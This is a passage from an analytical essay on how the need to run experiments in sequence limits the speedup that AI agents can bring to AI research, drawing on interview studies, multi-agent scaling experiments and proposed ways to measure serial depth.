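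Researchers can save most of this expense if they can predict results. Instead of covering every possibility, they run the follow-up to the likeliest result, then the follow-up to the likeliest result of that, and so on. Each wrong guess costs one extra run. The next table applies both methods to the running example, with ten rounds of 8-week runs and thinking that takes no time:

| Method | Experiments at once | Average number of successive runs | Total (weeks) | Speedup |
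|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-ups in advance | 1 | 10 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Every result covered, three rounds at a time | 111 | 4 | 32 | 3.75 |
| Every result covered, five rounds at a time | 11,111 | 2 | 16 | 7.5 |
| Every result covered, all ten rounds | 1.1 billion | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Best guess only, right half the time | at most 10 | 5.5 | 44 | 2.7 |
| Best guess only, right 90 percent of the time | at most 10 | 1.9 | 15.2 | 7.9 |

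Ten experiments chosen by a researcher who predicts results correctly 90 percent of the time make slightly more progress than 11,111 experiments that cover every possibility. An AI that is better at predicting results could therefore gain far more than one with more laboratories.

However, researchers learn least from the experiments they can predict best. If they are 90 percent sure of every result in a line of research, many of its rounds confirm what they expected, and they might have skipped some of them anyway. Prediction saves little time when the results are hard to guess. With ten equally likely results, a guess is right one time in ten, and the best-guess method gives a speedup of only 1.6.

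### Rounds that exist only for lack of capacity

Experiments run in sequence don't always depend on each other's results. SkyPilot, an open-source project for running jobs in the cloud, gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 16 GPUs and had it improve the training program of a small language model. Each experiment was a training run of exactly five minutes. In about eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments, usually 10 to 13 at a time.

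At one point the agent tested six model widths in one five-minute round. An agent with one GPU would have needed six rounds, even though no test depended on another's result. Running the tests in parallel saved five rounds without adding any experiments. Parallel work requires exponentially more experiments only where each result determines what the next experiment should be.

Some of the agent's search had to be done in sequence. The widest model that trained well in five minutes beat every earlier adjustment, and the agent had to find that width before it could tune the learning rate and other settings around it. The gains also shrank quickly, with the first 200 or so experiments reducing the model's prediction error by 0.022 and the next 500 reducing it by only 0.007.

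SkyPilot reports that the agent reached its best result in 8 hours, 9 times sooner than the 72 hours a simulated sequential agent took. The factor of 9 matches the increase in throughput, from about 10 experiments an hour to 90, and 72 hours is roughly what the 700 valid experiments would take at 10 an hour. The comparison therefore seems to assume that a sequential agent would need the same experiments. An agent that learned from each result before choosing the next experiment might need fewer.

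### A limit that more chips don't remove

Davidson, who argues that abundant thinking can largely make up for scarce computing power, has conceded that his case leaves this limit standing. In a reply to a reader, he pointed out that if experiments have to run in series and can't become shorter than some minimum, they could hold back progress regardless of how many chips a company has. He sketched the idea as

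progress per week = log(1000 + √(L · E))

where L is thinking and E is the supply of experiments. As it stands, the formula gives some progress even without any research, but subtracting log 1000 corrects that. It then has the same form as the tree of follow-ups, and the constant plays the part of b, the number of possible results. How hard a tenfold speedup is depends on how today's research effort, √(L · E), compares with 1,000:

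| Today's effort | Equivalent number of possible results per round | Increase in effort needed for a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 10.5-fold |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,023-fold |
| 9,000 | 10 | 1.1-billion-fold |

Davidson doesn't accept the formula, partly because its constant has to be chosen carefully. The constant must imply that today's researchers are far more productive than a much slower workforce would be, but that a much faster one would gain little. The table supports this objection, since the answer ranges from trivial to impossible depending on a number that nobody has measured. He also thinks the formula underestimates how much AI could improve and shorten experiments.

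His third objection is that the same formula, applied to other sciences, would imply that increasing research becomes useless beyond some point, which no science has reached. This objection is weaker, because a logarithm never stops rising and most of the growth in science has gone into new fields and projects, which don't have to wait for older ones to finish. Davidson accepts that sequential experiments will slow progress to some extent.

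### What AI researchers expect

In two interview studies, people who build AI systems discussed what would hold back automated research. Forethought held its five interviews in March 2024. Each researcher chose a real project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken if 30 fast AI copies had replaced every employee. The researchers then estimated how soon the company would make several years' worth of AI progress. In this scenario, the supply of chips kept growing at its recent rate, and there were enough extra chips to run the copies.

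Most of the five named the run time of experiments as the main constraint. Their estimates, converted to speedups, differ widely:

| Researcher | Speedup of one project | Speedup of the next 3 to 5 years of progress | Speedup over longer periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 (10 years), 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | not given |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | not given | 20 (60 years) |
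| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 (10 years) |
| 5 | not given | 3 | 5 to 10 (10 years) |

If the speedups came only from faster thinking, Amdahl's law would imply that thinking made up about a third of the first researcher's project, as in the running example, and 93 percent of the fourth's. The first and fifth researchers expected larger speedups over longer periods, while the fourth expected the initial tenfold speedup to fade to about threefold.

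The researchers differed most on how much AI could get out of each experiment. The first estimated that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would make the experimental work 5 percent faster, and the third estimated 10 times faster. One obstacle is that some techniques work only in large models. One interviewee suggested that training on human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-2. Another doubted that past experiments give much guidance about which ones to run next. If they don't, researchers would also be bad at predicting results, and running follow-ups before the results came in would be expensive.

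The interviews don't distinguish a shortage of chips from a need to work in sequence. One researcher mentioned a backlog of experiments waiting to run, which more chips would relieve. Forethought found the five researchers through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were in academia. Limited computing power came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and limited data in 5. Some of those who mentioned computing power saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others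 saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

The 25 participants were not asked for a speedup or for the number of rounds their work required, and one person sorted their answers into categories without a second person to check them. The study is more useful on whether AI could predict which ideas will work. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they most often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty. One PhD student said that most ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. An AI that could judge ideas without testing them would reduce the number of rounds, but these researchers think AI lacks that ability.

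### Many agents on one problem

Since 2025, several groups have measured what happens when more AI agents work on the same task. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested a research system built at Meta on 30 past machine learning competitions. Each agent had its own GPU, and the agents built on one another's best programs. The table gives the average position the system would have reached among the human competitors, as a percentile, with standard errors of three to five points:

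| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents achieved in 3 hours what one agent needed 24 hours to do, an eightfold speedup from four times as many agents. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think a single agent tends to get stuck improving a mediocre solution, while several can explore different ones. Adding another four agents brought almost no further improvement.

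The last row is the most relevant to serial depth. Eight agents working in parallel, starting every attempt from scratch, matched the single agent's 72-hour result within a day and then stopped improving. The agents that shared their programs kept improving, so part of the progress in this test depended on building on earlier attempts.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula in which performance rises with the logarithm of the number of agents multiplied by the logarithm of time. The formula puts eight agents at about the 74th percentile after 24 hours and a thousand agents, far beyond the data, at about the 87th. They chose the logarithms in advance, and the data cover only one to eight agents, so the good fit is weak evidence that returns stay logarithmic.

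Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, went up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, among them speeding up programs for GPUs and writing proofs that a computer can check. Each agent worked for 12 hours. When the agents worked separately and only the best result counted, 50 agents already brought 81 to 100 percent of the gain from 100. A simple model explains why. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts is about

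best score = μ + σ · √(2 · ln N)

Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the gain over the average by only 1.4. Returns diminish faster than in the tree of follow-ups, where the number of rounds grows with the logarithm itself.

The score of a single team sharing a forum fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. When they divided the 100 agents into ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result, the score was 8 to 30 percent higher than the single team's and, on average, 27 percent higher than that of 100 separate agents. The gap between small teams and separate agents was widest on a long mathematical proof, where the best separate agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. Teams did worse with one agent in charge. The useful number of agents therefore depends on how they are organized, as Trammell's model assumes.

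On a machine learning task, doubling an agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a second agent for the same 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points. The agent working alone was limited by a lack of useful things to try, not by a lack of time for more rounds.

*Agensh* (2026) ran the largest test, giving up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent's version passed 33.9 percent of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.9 percent, and 1,024 reached 55.1 percent. Going from one agent to 128 added about 8 points for each tenfold increase in agents, while going from 128 to 1,024 added about 4.6 points per tenfold increase. Rebuilding a program is also easier to divide up than research, because the finished program already exists and the tests show which parts are missing.

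Results conflict on training small language models, the task closest to AI research. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat a single agent on three other tasks but did no better on this one. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports better results than a single agent on a similar task, and attributes them to three teams that worked in parallel on the model's architecture, optimizer and training schedule. Dividing the work by subject may explain the difference, though the systems also differ in other ways.

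Parallel agents can also speed up physical experiments. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controls its own robot, tests its own idea for training that robot, and copies successful methods from the others. Groups with more agents and robots found a reliable method in much less time.

None of these tests resembles the running example very closely. A five-minute training run fits into a 12-hour session more than 100 times, so the agents rarely had to choose between waiting for a result and guessing it. The tests measure duplicated work and poor coordination well, but they provide much less evidence about research in which only three or four rounds fit into the available time.

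### Two ways to measure serial depth

Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. The aim is to separate the effect of crowding among researchers from that of ideas becoming harder to find, both of which slow progress. The experimenters could see how many agents it takes before extra ones mostly duplicate work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

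Wang and colleagues in effect ran this test, but with several team structures instead of improved tools. Running every group for the same period doesn't completely separate the two causes, though, because a larger group gets further and so reaches the harder ideas sooner. Comparing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result avoids this problem, as in the comparison of four agents working for 3 hours with one agent working for 24.

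An experimenter could also isolate serial depth by holding the number of experiments fixed and varying the number of rounds. A hundred training runs could be done one at a time, in ten rounds of ten, or all at once. If ten rounds got nearly as far as a hundred, most of the sequential steps would be unnecessary. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* shows that long tests of this kind are feasible. It describes 153 runs of up to eight days, each on eight GPUs, but these runs compare 18 AI models, not different numbers of agents or rounds.

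Trammell's longer paper suggests a second test, using the history of a problem people have already worked on. His example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes it as a small version of the work AI companies do to train large models. The contest has a long public record of improvements, and by April 2026 AI agents were credited with four recent ones.

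How much of this work had to be done in sequence depends on which improvements relied on earlier ones. Suppose two changes each cut training time by 10 percent. If each does so without the other, they are separable, so two people could have found them in parallel, and together they save 19 percent. If the second change helps only once the first is in place, someone probably had to find them in order. To test for this, an experimenter could apply each improvement in the record to the original program and measure how much of its gain remains. If the longest chain of dependent improvements in a set of 20 were five, five rounds could have been enough, and with rounds of equal length the work could have gone four times faster.

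The seven improvements in the *AutoScientists* run mostly affect different parts of the training program. This suggests that many of them are separable, but confirming that would require testing each one alone.

This test can underestimate serial depth. An improvement may work on the original program even if nobody would have thought of it without seeing an earlier result. The record also lists only successes, but many of the experiments that helped contributors decide what to try next probably failed.
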